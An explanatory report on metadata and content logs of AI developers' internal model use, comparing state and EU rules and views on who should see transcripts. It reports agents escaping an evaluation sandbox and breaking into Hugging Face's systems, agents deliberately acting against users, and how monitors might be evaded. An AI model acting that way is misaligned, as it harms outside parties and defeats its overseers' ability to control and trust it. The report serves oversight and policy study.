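# Metadata and content logs of AI developers' internal model use

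## What a record of internal model use contains

Companies that build large AI models also use them internally to write software, analyse experiments, generate training data and test other models, often before anyone outside the company has seen them. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic has described using its Mythos model widely inside the company during the later stages of the model's development. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite both statements in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* The public usually learns little more than this. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model running only on its developer's network generates none of the user reports, press coverage or scrutiny by competitors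 that a product on sale does. An outsider who wants to know how such a model was used therefore depends on the developer's records.

Records of internal model use come in two broad kinds, metadata and content logs. Metadata records that a query or job took place, with its time, account, model, hardware, duration and number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes, about four characters of English each), but none of the text. A content log holds the prompts, the outputs and the actions the model took. A transcript is the ordered content log of one session, including each call to an outside tool and its result. Developers, regulators and researchers disagree about whether metadata is enough and who should have access to either kind.

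Internal use here means use of a model by its developer's own staff, agents or automated systems, whether or not the company also sells the model. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and Kwon and Casper do the same. Charnock and colleagues deliberately depart from this, because a model on public sale may also do safety-critical work inside the company. Their argument is persuasive for record-keeping, because an engineer who lets a commercially available model edit training code leaves the same records as one who uses an unreleased model. Under the narrow definition, those records would stop counting as internal use on the day the model went on sale. Charnock and colleagues restrict their own term to "privileged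 tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or core infrastructure, whereas the definition here also includes trivial questions.

### One session, record by record

A researcher might open a chat window on the company network, paste in an error message from a failed experiment and ask what it means. This exchange consists of one request and one reply, and takes less than a minute.

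Suppose an engineer gives a task to an agent, a model that works over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a code repository. She asks it to find out why a training run has slowed down and to fix the cause, then goes to a meeting. Over the next four hours the agent reads source files, runs tests, edits the code that loads the training data, launches a short trial run on a few dozen chips, reads the results and edits the code again. The example is invented, but Kwon and Casper list access to proprietary code, write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs among the permissions that internal systems can receive.

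The company's identity system first records the engineer's login, with her account, the time and perhaps the device. When she submits the task, the gateway in front of the model logs a line with the time, account, session identifier, model version, input and output token counts, and duration. It logs another line each time the agent calls the model for its next step, so her one instruction may produce several hundred lines, compared with one for the researcher's question. The scaffold, the software that runs the agent and connects it to its tools, usually resends the accumulated transcript to the model at every step, so the input tokens of a long session add up to far more than the text that people and the model wrote.

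A useful entry for the model version identifies the exact weights, the version of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text), the tools and the safeguards in force. A record with only the model's name would not distinguish the restricted variant from the unrestricted one. Developers often use "helpful-only" variants internally, which comply with any request, and staff can in some cases change the system prompt or the model's tools, according to Kwon and Casper.

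The record also contains text. The prompt consists of the engineer's instruction, the system prompt and any files the scaffold loaded. The outputs contain the agent's replies and, with many models, its written reasoning. Each tool call has a name (such as "shell"), arguments (the exact command) and a result (whatever the shell printed). The edits are also stored in the code repository, which records every change line by line with a time and an author. The listed author may well be the engineer's account, even though the agent wrote the lines. The job scheduler, the program that allocates chips, logs the trial run. The chips produce telemetry, which consists of regular measurements of utilisation, power draw and network traffic and contains no text.

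| Record | Typical fields | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Account, time, device | Metadata |
| Model request | Time, account, session, model version, token counts, duration | Metadata |
| Prompt | Instruction, system prompt, loaded files | Content |
| Output | Replies, written reasoning | Content |
| Tool call | Tool name; arguments and result | Name borderline, the rest content |
| File change | Time and author; file path; altered lines | Time and author metadata, path borderline, lines content |
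| Scheduler entry | Owner, number of chips, start, end; job title; command | Owner and figures metadata, title borderline, command content |
| Chip telemetry | Utilisation, power draw, network traffic | Metadata |

This sorting is close to the one in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the UK and US government AI institutes, the evaluation organisation METR and several other bodies. The guide divides logs into model inputs, model outputs, interactions with the environment (such as tool outputs and terminal commands) and metadata. The first three count as content in this report. The guide's scheme grew out of test sessions and does not list scheduler entries or chip telemetry, which matter more once an agent can start its own jobs.

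These records sit in different systems, and somebody has to join them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To establish which version of the chatbot was live and who had approved it, the bank's investigators must search experiment trackers, release logs, configuration files and email threads. An AI developer would face the same search unless the request, the tool calls and the scheduler entry all carry the same session identifier. The paper also proposes recording approvals and waivers, with the reasons for them, alongside the technical events. This is sensible because a transcript of the engineer's session contains every change the agent made to the training code, but may not show whether anyone had authorised an agent to touch that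 code.

### Fields on the border

Dubois and colleagues list task descriptions among the metadata, along with timestamps and token counts. Yet a description such as "remove refusals from the biology model" gives away nearly as much as the prompt would. File paths can be just as revealing, both to a competitor and to a model. Dubois and colleagues recount that in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, error messages exposed the full path of the evaluation, apparently including a folder called "benchmark", and so revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. Researchers discovered this only later.

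A workable test for separating metadata from content is where a field's value comes from. A field is metadata if a machine measures its value or picks it from a short fixed list, and content if a person or a model composes the value freely, however short it is. Most tool names are therefore metadata, since a company keeps a register of its tools and "browser" reveals little, but the arguments of a tool call are content. File paths are also content. So are job titles, because a scheduler typically accepts whatever title the researcher types. Project labels can be either, since an accounting code such as P-114 is metadata but a name such as "reasoning-distillation" is content. The test is imperfect here, because P-114 is as informative as the name to anyone who has the list of codes.

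The model's written reasoning counts as content, since the model composes it and Dubois and colleagues place it among the outputs, though the number of reasoning tokens is metadata. Whether a log contains the reasoning depends on the model and the set-up. A developer could store replies and tool calls, discard the reasoning and still describe itself as keeping content logs. A claim that a company "logs content" therefore doesn't establish whether it keeps the reasoning, which is one of the things an investigator would most want to read.

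Some metadata is derived from content. A scanner, which may be a simple word search or another language model, can go through a transcript and attach a label such as "coding" or "refused". Such labels would help with the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues want from developers, including the kinds of task that internal models perform and how long they run without human steering. Timestamps on the human's messages give some idea of the running time, but the kind of task is harder to determine without processing the text at least once. After the developer deletes the text, nobody can check the labels, which are sometimes wrong. In the worked example of Dubois and colleagues, a search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals in a set of cybersecurity tests but missed others that the models had phrased differently.

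### Capture, retention and access

What a developer captures, how long it keeps the records and who may read them are separate decisions, though people arguing about logging often treat them as one. Ojewale and colleagues divide their design in much the same way, into small programs that emit events, a store that accepts additions but no alterations, and an interface for auditors.

"Content logging" can describe many combinations of capture, retention and access. A company can capture every prompt and delete it after thirty days. It can keep transcripts for years and open them only after an incident. It can also run a scanner over all the text in real time and store only the verdict. A rule on access can satisfy an employee who dislikes the idea of a manager browsing her prompts, but a shorter retention period (the time before deletion) would do more for a security team that fears theft of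 the whole store.

A company can fix its retention and access rules later, but it cannot recover a prompt that no system captured. Capture also determines completeness, meaning that every relevant event produced a record. Integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the records since, depends on how the company stores them.

### What current rules require

Of the four legal texts that bear most directly on the question, only the EU AI Act requires event logging. That requirement applies to one class of systems and may exclude most internal use.

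The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The provisions on safety frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports do not require developers to record queries, keep prompts or store transcripts. They do require developers to keep, for five years, any passages they redact from their published documents. The Office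 must restrict access to the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know.

Logging can still become compulsory indirectly. A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If a company commits in that framework to logging its agents' sessions, it is legally required to do so. This creates an awkward incentive to leave logging out of the framework, since a company that makes no such commitment avoids the obligation.

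The incident rules have a similar weakness. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer that keeps few records will presumably discover fewer incidents, and so have fewer to report.

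New York's RAISE Act, with amendments the governor signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026). It closely follows California's law. Neither the section on reporting duties (New York State Senate, *§ 1422. Reporting*, 2026) nor the section on framework duties (New York State Senate, *§ 1421. Transparency requirements*, 2026) requires developers to keep usage logs. New York's law is stricter in a few details. The state office must agree to any reporting schedule other than a quarterly one, and developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Large developers must also register, with a statement that identifies the company, its addresses, its owners and its contact persons, but the section does not list internal models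 or their uses among the required contents (New York State Senate, *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

Both state laws call for developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper observe that neither law defines "extensively". If a regulator defined it by volume or duration of use, developers would need metadata to know whether their use qualified.

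The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice spells out duties under the AI Act for the developers that sign it. Measure 7.1 requires a model report to describe past and expected uses of the model, including its use in developing, overseeing or evaluating models. Charnock and colleagues object that neither this measure nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal deployments a developer should disclose. A few paragraphs might satisfy Measure 7.1, and the wording they quote does not call for a log.

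The measure also may not cover a model that the company never sells. Kwon and Casper note that a detailed model report is due when a developer places a model on the market, and conclude that for purely internal systems, European regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's processes. But they also cite Recital 97 of the AI Act, under which a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. They read "putting into service" as including the developer's own use. If the recital is enough to establish this, many internal models would need a full report too, but their paper does not settle whether it is.

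Article 12 of the AI Act is the only one of these provisions specifically about logs. Ojewale and colleagues summarise it as requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to implement automatic logging that lets regulators verify whether a system operated in line with its intended purpose and the applicable obligations. This describes a record of events during operation, which need not be a full transcript. Whether a system is legally high-risk depends largely on its purpose, and an agent that speeds up training code does not clearly qualify.

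### Independent verification

Kwon and Casper compared SB 53 and the RAISE Act with the EU rules and a federal bill, and found that neither state law has an independent verification mechanism. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying evaluation data, methods or raw incident logs, and they have no technical means to check those summaries against what happens inside the company. Both laws let officials share certain reports with other agencies, but sharing them adds no evidence. Kwon and Casper mention continuous logging as one possible remedy, but the auditable records they have in mind cover system modifications, capability evaluations and incident reports, not prompts or queries.

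GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, reads the California law more generously. It describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims about risks and their own practices. The two readings may differ partly over what "verify" means. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, backs this with civil penalties and protects employees who report violations, so the state can act on a false summary once it learns of one. Kwon and Casper are looking for a routine check of the summary against the company's own records by an outsider, which the provisions on risk summaries do not include. An earlier version of the bill came closer by requiring independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement to address opposition concerns, according to the California Assembly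 Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Illinois has since enacted the audit requirement that California dropped. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit but may impose security and confidentiality protocols. Like the other two states, Illinois also requires quarterly summaries of internal-use risk assessments, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

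Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirmed that California and New York still did not require independent audits in July 2026. The largest American developers are likely to fall under all three states' laws, however, so they will probably soon face audits under the Illinois law. An Illinois auditor could reasonably ask to see logs of internal use, but the law firms' accounts mention no duty to create them, so a developer may have none to show.

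In September 2026, California enacted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate who may audit AI companies. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An executive order that followed within days raises the possibility of placing state-credentialed verifiers on site at frontier companies. On 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including ongoing oversight requirements, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that includes an independent external auditor. The accord is voluntary and sets no detailed technical standards for what the auditor must test, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Bills in Congress that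 would make audits mandatory had not become law as of November, according to Tam's overview, *United States*.

New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Reviewing a framework, which is a statement of policy, is different from checking what staff and agents did with a model. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would come closer to such a check. It would require a third-party verifier to report annually on whether a developer has complied with its framework. It would also require the state office to issue a regulation by July 2028 setting the level of access that developers must give the verifier. If the bill passes, the office could use that regulation to decide whether a verifier sees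 transcripts, metadata or neither.

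## Three views of what should be recorded and who should see it

Where the law does not specify which records developers must keep, one view is that metadata is enough. A second is that developers should record content comprehensively. A third is that the text should stay inside the company, and outsiders should get totals, summaries or supervised access. The second and third are compatible, since a company could store every transcript and show regulators only a quarterly summary.

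### Metadata alone

The case for recording metadata alone is reconstructed here from proposals for reporting computing power and from the principles of data protection. The nearest thing to a defender is Ansari (2026), whose *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of governing AI at inference, when a trained model answers queries. Ansari doesn't claim that metadata is enough, and several of these mechanisms work on content, such as filters on a model's outputs and inspection of its written reasoning.

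Rules on training already work much like this. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and a regulator can apply that threshold without seeing the training data or code. Ansari objects that such rules stop at training. A model can gain capability without further training, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts at a problem, and the thresholds do not count that computation. Someone who favoured metadata could therefore present a duty to report internal inference as a modest extension of an existing method.

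Logging metadata would also cost little. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already count the tokens in each commercial request, partly because they bill for them. They also count reasoning tokens separately and link requests to accounts. Ansari rates per-query accounting as deployable now and expects that developers could technically comply in the near term if a regulator required it. A company that meters its customers could presumably meter its own staff with much the same software, and the fields would be similar across developers. But Ansari's evidence comes from commercial services, and a researcher inside a company who has direct access to a model's weights may be able to run the model without going through the metered gateway.

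Numbers are also harder to dispute than text. Two readers of a transcript may disagree about whether the model was deceiving anyone, but they will seldom disagree about whether it produced 40,000 tokens in an hour. An inspector can check token counts against chip time and power use, since producing tokens takes both. Someone outside the company may even hold a second set of figures. Ansari cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues that the firms supplying computing power should act as record-keepers and verifiers. This could work for a developer that rents its chips, but a developer with its own data centres has no such supplier. The supplier would also probably know only how long the chips ran, not how many queries they served.

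Ansari's own analysis weakens this part of the case. Ansari tests each mechanism against four kinds of adversary (the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes it) at three levels of capability. The readiness ratings hold only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. With internal use, the developer is also the deployer, and its staff are the users. A regulator using the developer's token counts would therefore depend on the cooperation of the company under inspection.

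The argument from privacy is stronger. Under the European principle of data minimisation, an organisation should hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Some commercial customers already have similar protection. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but Ansari notes that customers can also opt for zero data retention. Even then, the company has to count their tokens to bill them. A defender of metadata could reasonably argue that an engineer's half-formed ideas deserve as much protection as a customer's documents.

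Data minimisation does not settle whether to keep the text, because the answer depends on the purpose. A regulator needs the text to find out what an agent did to the training code, so the principle allows keeping it for that purpose. The principle counts against keeping it to check whether internal use exceeded a limit, since that check does not require the text. Metadata also raises privacy problems. Ansari points out that monitoring each query affects the privacy of individual users in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

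Token counts don't show what kind of work a model was doing. Ansari describes a technique that might partly show this without anyone reading the text. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parts of the network, known as experts, process each piece of text, so a log of which experts were active might distinguish writing code from recalling facts. Ansari estimates that this is two to three years away, and none of the providers in the study offers it. Even if it worked, it would sort sessions only into broad types, so it would not distinguish an agent repairing the training code from one sabotaging it.

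### Comprehensive recording

Anthropic, by contrast, aims to move toward an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development by 1 January 2027. The goal appears in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals introduced in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic aims to establish "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" and plans to use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, both people and AI models.

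The company wants to prevent theft and sabotage of its models and to ensure that Claude, its main model, follows the Constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. It also wants to be sure that no insider, attacker or AI model has manipulated training. The company does not mention prompts or transcripts in this goal, but the goal would be difficult to achieve without them. Metadata might expose a theft, since copying a large model moves a lot of data, but checking whether Claude has followed the Constitution requires reading records of what it wrote and did.

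Anthropic's timeline strengthens the argument. The company considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, and it expects to reach the "eyes on everything" state by then. An investigator can ask human researchers afterwards what they did and why, but once agents do most of the research, there may be nobody who remembers, and the logs become the main evidence.

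The goal was still open in Anthropic's roadmap of 19 October 2026, about ten weeks before the deadline, with the same wording and date as in the 5 May version. The October update reports progress on several other goals, including an automated system for finding weaknesses in safeguards, but not on this one. The roadmap also does not give the share of internal activity that the records already cover.

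Charnock and colleagues overstate the goal by describing it as a commitment to centralised logs. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic calls its roadmap goals "no hard commitments", although it does commit to pursuing the relevant ones once its models reach its threshold for automated research. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reasonably puts quotation marks around "moving towards", since partial progress would satisfy those words. The word "critical" also gives Anthropic discretion. It could decide, perhaps rightly, that a researcher's quick question about an error message isn't a critical activity.

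thezvi has a deeper objection. The safeguards that Anthropic plans for automated research, including these records, are in his view good and necessary but miss the central danger, which is that models improve so quickly that they outsmart the people overseeing them. This is a fair criticism of a safety plan that relies on logging. It is less damaging to logging as a source of evidence, because a transcript can be worth keeping even if it would not have prevented the event it describes.

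Anthropic has also described the drawbacks of keeping no text, though for customers rather than staff. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and abandoned roadmap items, includes a goal on data retention. The company offers many customers zero retention, but says that doing so for all of them would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse and learn from real use. It finished an internal analysis in March 2026, and in May decided against setting a new public goal because it was already working on a major project to improve retention practices for certain future models. The argument against universal zero retention applies fairly well to internal use, since misuse by an employee is no easier to recognise from a token count than misuse by a customer, and the employee may have a model with fewer safeguards.

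METR wants transcripts for a narrower purpose, investigating serious incidents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR responded by proposing that companies track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The researchers would need complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident. They would also need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

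METR asks for so much because of the questions it wants an investigation to answer. Metadata could largely show which models took part and which safeguards were active. But someone has to read what the agents wrote to establish how the agent's reasoning developed during the incident, whether it took steps to deceive people, and whether several copies of a model colluded. There may be a lot to read, since Hugging Face's own analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

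METR asks for transcripts only after serious incidents, but its request affects everyday logging. A company can't know in advance which sessions an investigator will want, so it has to record every session in which something could go badly wrong. It also has to keep those records for longer than it takes to notice a problem. The Decoder reports that at OpenAI, at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and the discovery that the company's own models were responsible. A company that deleted its transcripts after three days would have had none from the start of the incident.

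OpenAI later gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called this "an excellent precedent". The case is good evidence that a developer can record this material and show some of it to outsiders. It is weaker evidence for recording everything, because the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, which a company has more reason to log closely than ordinary office use.

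### Keeping the text inside the company

Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose a good deal about internal use without handing over the logs. They group the information into four categories and list questions that developers should answer in each. They do not specify which records should support the answers, so the last column of the table lists the likely ones.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Likely supporting records |
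|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; scores on a few public benchmarks; broad differences in ability; share of internal inference | Test results; metadata for the share |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models run without human steering; share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how | Content or labels for the tasks; timestamps; code repository |
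| Safety mitigations | Safeguards in place, such as monitoring or interaction logging; how the developer stress-tested them; scores on tests of misalignment | Policy documents; test results |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; staff policies; behaviours the developer monitors and its planned responses; how it reviews its practices; who has access | Policy documents; account records |

Interaction logging appears here as one example of a safeguard. A developer would disclose that it keeps logs but would not share the logs themselves.

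The share of internal inference is the item closest to a direct measurement of use. A developer would report what proportion of its internal inference runs on internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. The unit could be FLOPs (arithmetic operations), GPU-hours (hours of chip time) or tokens. Charnock and colleagues argue that the figure would help outsiders estimate what the internal models can do, because a model can achieve more when it can use more computation on each problem. A shift of computing power towards internal use could also indicate that a company is automating its research.

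The internal model's share of use can vary considerably with the unit of measurement. Suppose that a company's staff and agents process 10 trillion tokens in a month, 4 trillion with a large internal model and 6 trillion with a small public one. The internal model's share is 40 percent of tokens. If the large model needs ten times as much computation per token, its share of FLOPs is 40 out of 46, or about 87 percent. GPU-hours could produce a third figure, because chips differ in speed and efficiency. A developer that can choose the unit can pick the one that makes it look better, so a regulator would be wise to fix the unit in advance.

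Charnock and colleagues use a broad definition that includes models on public sale, which could also make the measure uninformative. Most capable models at an AI developer probably write some research code, so the reported share could approach 100 percent. Elsewhere they describe the same measure as comparing internally deployed models with public ones, which leaves it unclear how to count a model that is both. Separate figures for released and unreleased models would avoid the problem. A developer could calculate them from metadata alone if each entry identified the model version.

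Charnock and colleagues propose two reports on internal model use, one public and one confidential. The public report would give high-level answers, with redactions where necessary, and the confidential one would give more detail to regulators or to independent evaluators such as METR. For example, the public might learn that a company uses its models for coding and for generating training data, while a regulator would also learn which pipelines the models work on and how independently. A company could publish a normalised summary of its computing use and give the GPU-hours only in the confidential report. It could tell auditors immediately which family an unreleased model belongs to, and tell everyone else after a short delay.

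The two channels are meant to protect sensitive details about computing power and safeguards. Exact figures for computing power could reveal a company's research strategy or alert competitors to a new training run long before release. They might also push competitors to speed up their own automation. Charnock and colleagues think a company can usually describe how it trains a model to behave well without exposing a weakness, but that details of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it.

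Confidentiality may also produce better information. A company that has to publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look too closely at its own practices. Reviewers can make companies less defensive by agreeing to keep their findings private. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Few companies would invite that kind of work if every weakness became public before they could fix it.

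Reports would be due every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's internal use changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular standalone report to a chapter in the document that accompanies a new model, because much internal use has no connection with any particular release. They also name four disclosures that a developer should put first:

- the concerning behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond to them
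- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones
- the safeguards on its internal models
- the proportion of changes to its training pipelines that a human expert reviews, and the methods of review

Only the last of these requires a quantity that an inspector could recalculate from routine records. The list does not include the share of internal inference. A developer could therefore meet the priority requirements largely by describing its policies, with few usage records.

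Stix and colleagues would restrict the audience further. They recommend that companies share critical information about internal systems with select stakeholders, such as cleared employees and relevant government agencies, in documents prepared before internal use begins. This information covers each system's capabilities, evaluations and safety measures, and their summary of the recommendation does not mention usage records. Inside the company, they would set up an oversight board and a separate team to enforce the rules on use through technical monitoring and human review. That team would presumably need access to content logs, even though outsiders would not see them.

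Under this approach, outsiders cannot check the summary, which is the same weakness Kwon and Casper found in the state laws. Charnock and colleagues concede this but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written report can count against them if its claims turn out to be false. This is too optimistic for internal use, where a false claim may never be discovered unless someone compares it with the underlying records. Charnock and colleagues also let developers decide, for now, which answers are public and which are confidential.

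Supervised access is a partial remedy. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 drew on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on extensive non-public information. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The four companies seem very unlikely to have volunteered all of these in a public summary. Such arrangements depend on the evaluator's ability to keep secrets, so METR (2026) keeps outputs from private models and information about internal incidents behind information barriers. They also depend on the companies' willingness to take part, which a law could change.

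### Alternatives to mandatory logs

A sceptic might regard any legal duty to keep logs as the wrong tool, and would find some support in proposals that rely on people instead. A law that specifies log fields could soon be out of date, and a company could comply with it while important conversations took place outside the logged systems. An employee can report something that no system captured. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposes making it illegal for a developer to lie about compliance with its own safety framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover staff who exposed the lie. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes auditors who report directly to the board and can interview staff, read incident records and examine technical systems. Neither work argues against logging,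 and the second includes logs among the evidence that auditors might use. An audit team can ask better questions than those on a fixed reporting form, and can test whether the logs capture the interactions that matter. But it would struggle to reconstruct a four-hour agent session from interviews, especially if the engineer was not watching the session. Audits and whistleblowers therefore seem more useful for using and checking records than for replacing them.

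### The factual questions

Much of the disagreement is about what each kind of record can prove. If timestamps and token counts are enough to establish that a company followed its rules, keeping the text creates a risk for little benefit. If most violations leave the same metadata as honest work, a regulator with only metadata will miss them. Every position also relies on records that the company produces, so it matters whether outsiders can verify that the records are complete and unaltered. Anthropic's recent decision to sign all its internal token traffic is one attempt to make such records more trustworthy.

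Comprehensive recording costs the most, because a company has to read its transcripts as well as store them, as OpenAI does when it monitors its internal coding agents. It also puts employee privacy and confidential research at risk. The severity of these risks depends on what the stored prompts would reveal about the people who wrote them, and on how much a thief or a careless inspector could learn from them about unpublished work. If access controls can contain these harms, a company can keep the text and restrict who reads it. Otherwise, it is safest not to store transcripts at all, and the case for recording only metadata becomes much stronger.

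## What metadata can prove about compliance

Suppose an AI developer operates under five rules for the internal use of a new model:

- Nobody uses the model before its approval date.
- Only staff on a list have access to it.
- Automated AI research takes up at most 20 percent of the company's internal computing.
- No offensive cyber work takes place outside a test range, a closed network for practising attacks.
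- A human reviews every change to the training pipeline.

The company and its records are invented. The model, Heron, receives approval on 10 June, and the accounts on the list are u117, u131 and u204. An inspector receives the month's metadata and no text. It includes these four rows:

| Time | Account | Event | Purpose code | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 22:14 | u117 | Request to Heron | Evaluation | 3,100 tokens |
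| 11 June, 09:02 | svc09 | Heron agent session and the jobs it started; tool: shell | Product | 2,400 chip-hours |
| 12 June, 14:30 | u204 | Heron agent session; tools: shell, port scanner | Security | 60 chip-hours |
| 13 June, 16:40 | u131 | Change to training pipeline; u088 approved it at 16:41 | Training | 600 lines |

### Dates, accounts and quantities

The first row proves a breach because it shows that account u117 sent a request to Heron the day before its approval. The inspector doesn't need to know what the request was about. The login system and the gateway keep separate times, so a clock error could explain the early date only if both were wrong in the same way.

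The identity of the model is easier to dispute. Kwon and Casper observe that companies can fine-tune internal models continuously, because these models face less pressure to stay stable than products on sale. If the developer retrains Heron slightly on 20 June, a hash of the weights (a short code that changes whenever the weights do) would show that the model differs from the approved one. Whether the approval still covers it depends on the wording of the rule. California's and New York's laws have a similar gap, since neither defines which changes to a system require a new disclosure between quarterly reports.

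Accounts u117 and u204 are on the access list, but svc09 belongs to an automated program, so the inspector cannot see who started that session. Kwon and Casper describe internal set-ups in which one AI system decides which others to call. An employee who is not on the list could therefore reach Heron by giving a task to an assistant that has its own access. The inspector can detect this from the metadata if every call records both the account of the person who made the original request and the account of the program that passed it on.

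To check the compute cap, the inspector needs the total compute used internally and the share used for AI research. She can check the total against the hardware. If the developer has 2,000 chips for internal work, they can supply at most 1,440,000 chip-hours in June. The share depends on whether the purpose codes are accurate. Suppose the chips ran all month and the jobs coded as AI research add up to 260,000 chip-hours, or about 18 percent. The session in the second row is coded "product". If its agents were actually rewriting training code, and similar sessions add up to 40,000 chip-hours, the true share is almost 21 percent.

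A wrong purpose code is as easy to pick as the right one, and picking it isn't necessarily dishonest. An agent that speeds up software used by both product and research teams could reasonably be given either a product or a research code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI systems have taken over AI research, including the distribution of computing across activities, but notes that companies would still have to develop systems for classifying how computing is used.

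### Cyber work and human review

The session in the third row used a port scanner, a program that finds which services a computer exposes to a network. A security engineer checking the company's own servers would produce the same row as an agent preparing to break into someone else's.

Records of network connections would narrow this down, because they could show whether the session contacted anything outside the test range, though not why. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, connection records could presumably have shown traffic to its servers. But developers routinely download models and data from Hugging Face, so the traffic alone would not have proved an attack. An agent can also write a working attack program without connecting to anything, and then the only evidence is in the text.

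The last row shows that someone using account u088 approved a change to the training pipeline, but not that anyone read it. Few people could review 600 lines of code in a minute, so the inspector has good reason to ask questions. An approval after two hours would look better, but the reviewer may have spent that time doing something else. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that companies may also mean different things by human review, from a quick glance to a detailed audit.

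Metadata can prove some breaches of the review rule, such as a change that went live without any approval or with approval only from an agent's account. It cannot prove compliance, because an approval leaves the same record whether or not the approver read the code.

### Proving that something did not happen

One row was enough to prove that someone used Heron early, but to prove that nobody did, the inspector would need every row from before 10 June and would have to know that none was missing.

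An inspector can sometimes use recorded quantities to rule out additional computing. If the records account for all 1,440,000 chip-hours, and the figures for each job are right, nobody ran an additional job of 100,000 chip-hours on those chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies this reasoning to forged evidence. An inspector can rerun part of a job to check that a developer did the work it declared. If she also has reliable accounts of computing use, she may be able to assume that the developer had no more computing power for faking the results than the declared job would have taken.

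This works only for large jobs. An error of 1 percent in the June accounts is 14,400 chip-hours, or 20 chips running all month. A small fine-tuning job or a great many chats could go undetected within that error.

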